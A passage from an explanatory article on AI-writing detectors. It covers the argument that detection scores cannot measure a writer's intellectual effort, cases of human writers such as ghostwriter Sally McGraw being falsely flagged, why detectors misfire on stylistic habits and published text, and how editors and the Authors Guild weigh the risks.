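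His main argument would hold even if every label were correct. Two researchers could end up with identical text, one by asking a model for an argument and accepting it unread, the other by developing the same argument in a long, critical exchange with the model and then asking it to write up the result. No detector can distinguish these cases using only the finished text, however finely it divides the text or however many categories it uses. A percentage therefore can't establish how much of the intellectual work a person did.

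Ronacher tried something close to the reverse. He had Claude Opus 5 write a short political post from an outline that a model had helped him draw up, then rewrote every sentence himself, keeping the structure and general ideas. The correct percentage depends on whether the reader cares about the wording, which is his, or the plan, which is largely a machine's.

This is a strong objection to using detectors to measure thought or effort. It is weaker when a magazine only wants to know whether a model wrote the sentences, and Las Vergnas accepts that detectors can be highly accurate on that question without contradicting his argument. He proposes that authors document their work with drafts, sources and records of their exchanges with a model. He acknowledges that this documentation is always partial and doesn't want it to become compulsory surveillance. It would also have helped deBoer more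 than a second scan.

### What flagged writers told NPR

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience in nonfiction, sent a sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw told NPR that she had written it all herself. The client paid for the samples but hired someone else, citing experience and fit. McGraw believes she was not hired because of the flags.

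Agreement among several detectors adds little evidence if they all react to the same habits of style. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, listed some of these habits for NPR, including the word "delve", frequent em dashes and ideas grouped in threes.

Published work can also be wrongly flagged because language models may have trained on it. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own 2019 book, and one detector rated a passage as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Callison-Burch explains that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model, which can mislead zero-shot detectors. This matters less for trained classifiers such as Pangram's, and it can't explain a flag on an unpublished sample like McGraw's.

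The Authors Guild, which represents writers in the United States, warned in May 2026 that a false positive can make an author lose a contract and a reputation, but acknowledged that undetected AI writing can make readers lose trust. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, has faced the kind of pressure that leads editors to use detectors. Monthly submissions doubled from about 1,100 in 2021, and he had to close the portal for a time in 2023. He doesn't use detectors to screen submissions, but thinks they could help editors who check the findings. He would reject a suspect story without accusing its author.

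McGraw now avoids certain words and her habitual em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping her writing will look more human. This may not help much. Callison-Burch says that detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece, and changing the punctuation in Las Vergnas's trials did not alter the verdict on the machine-written abstracts.
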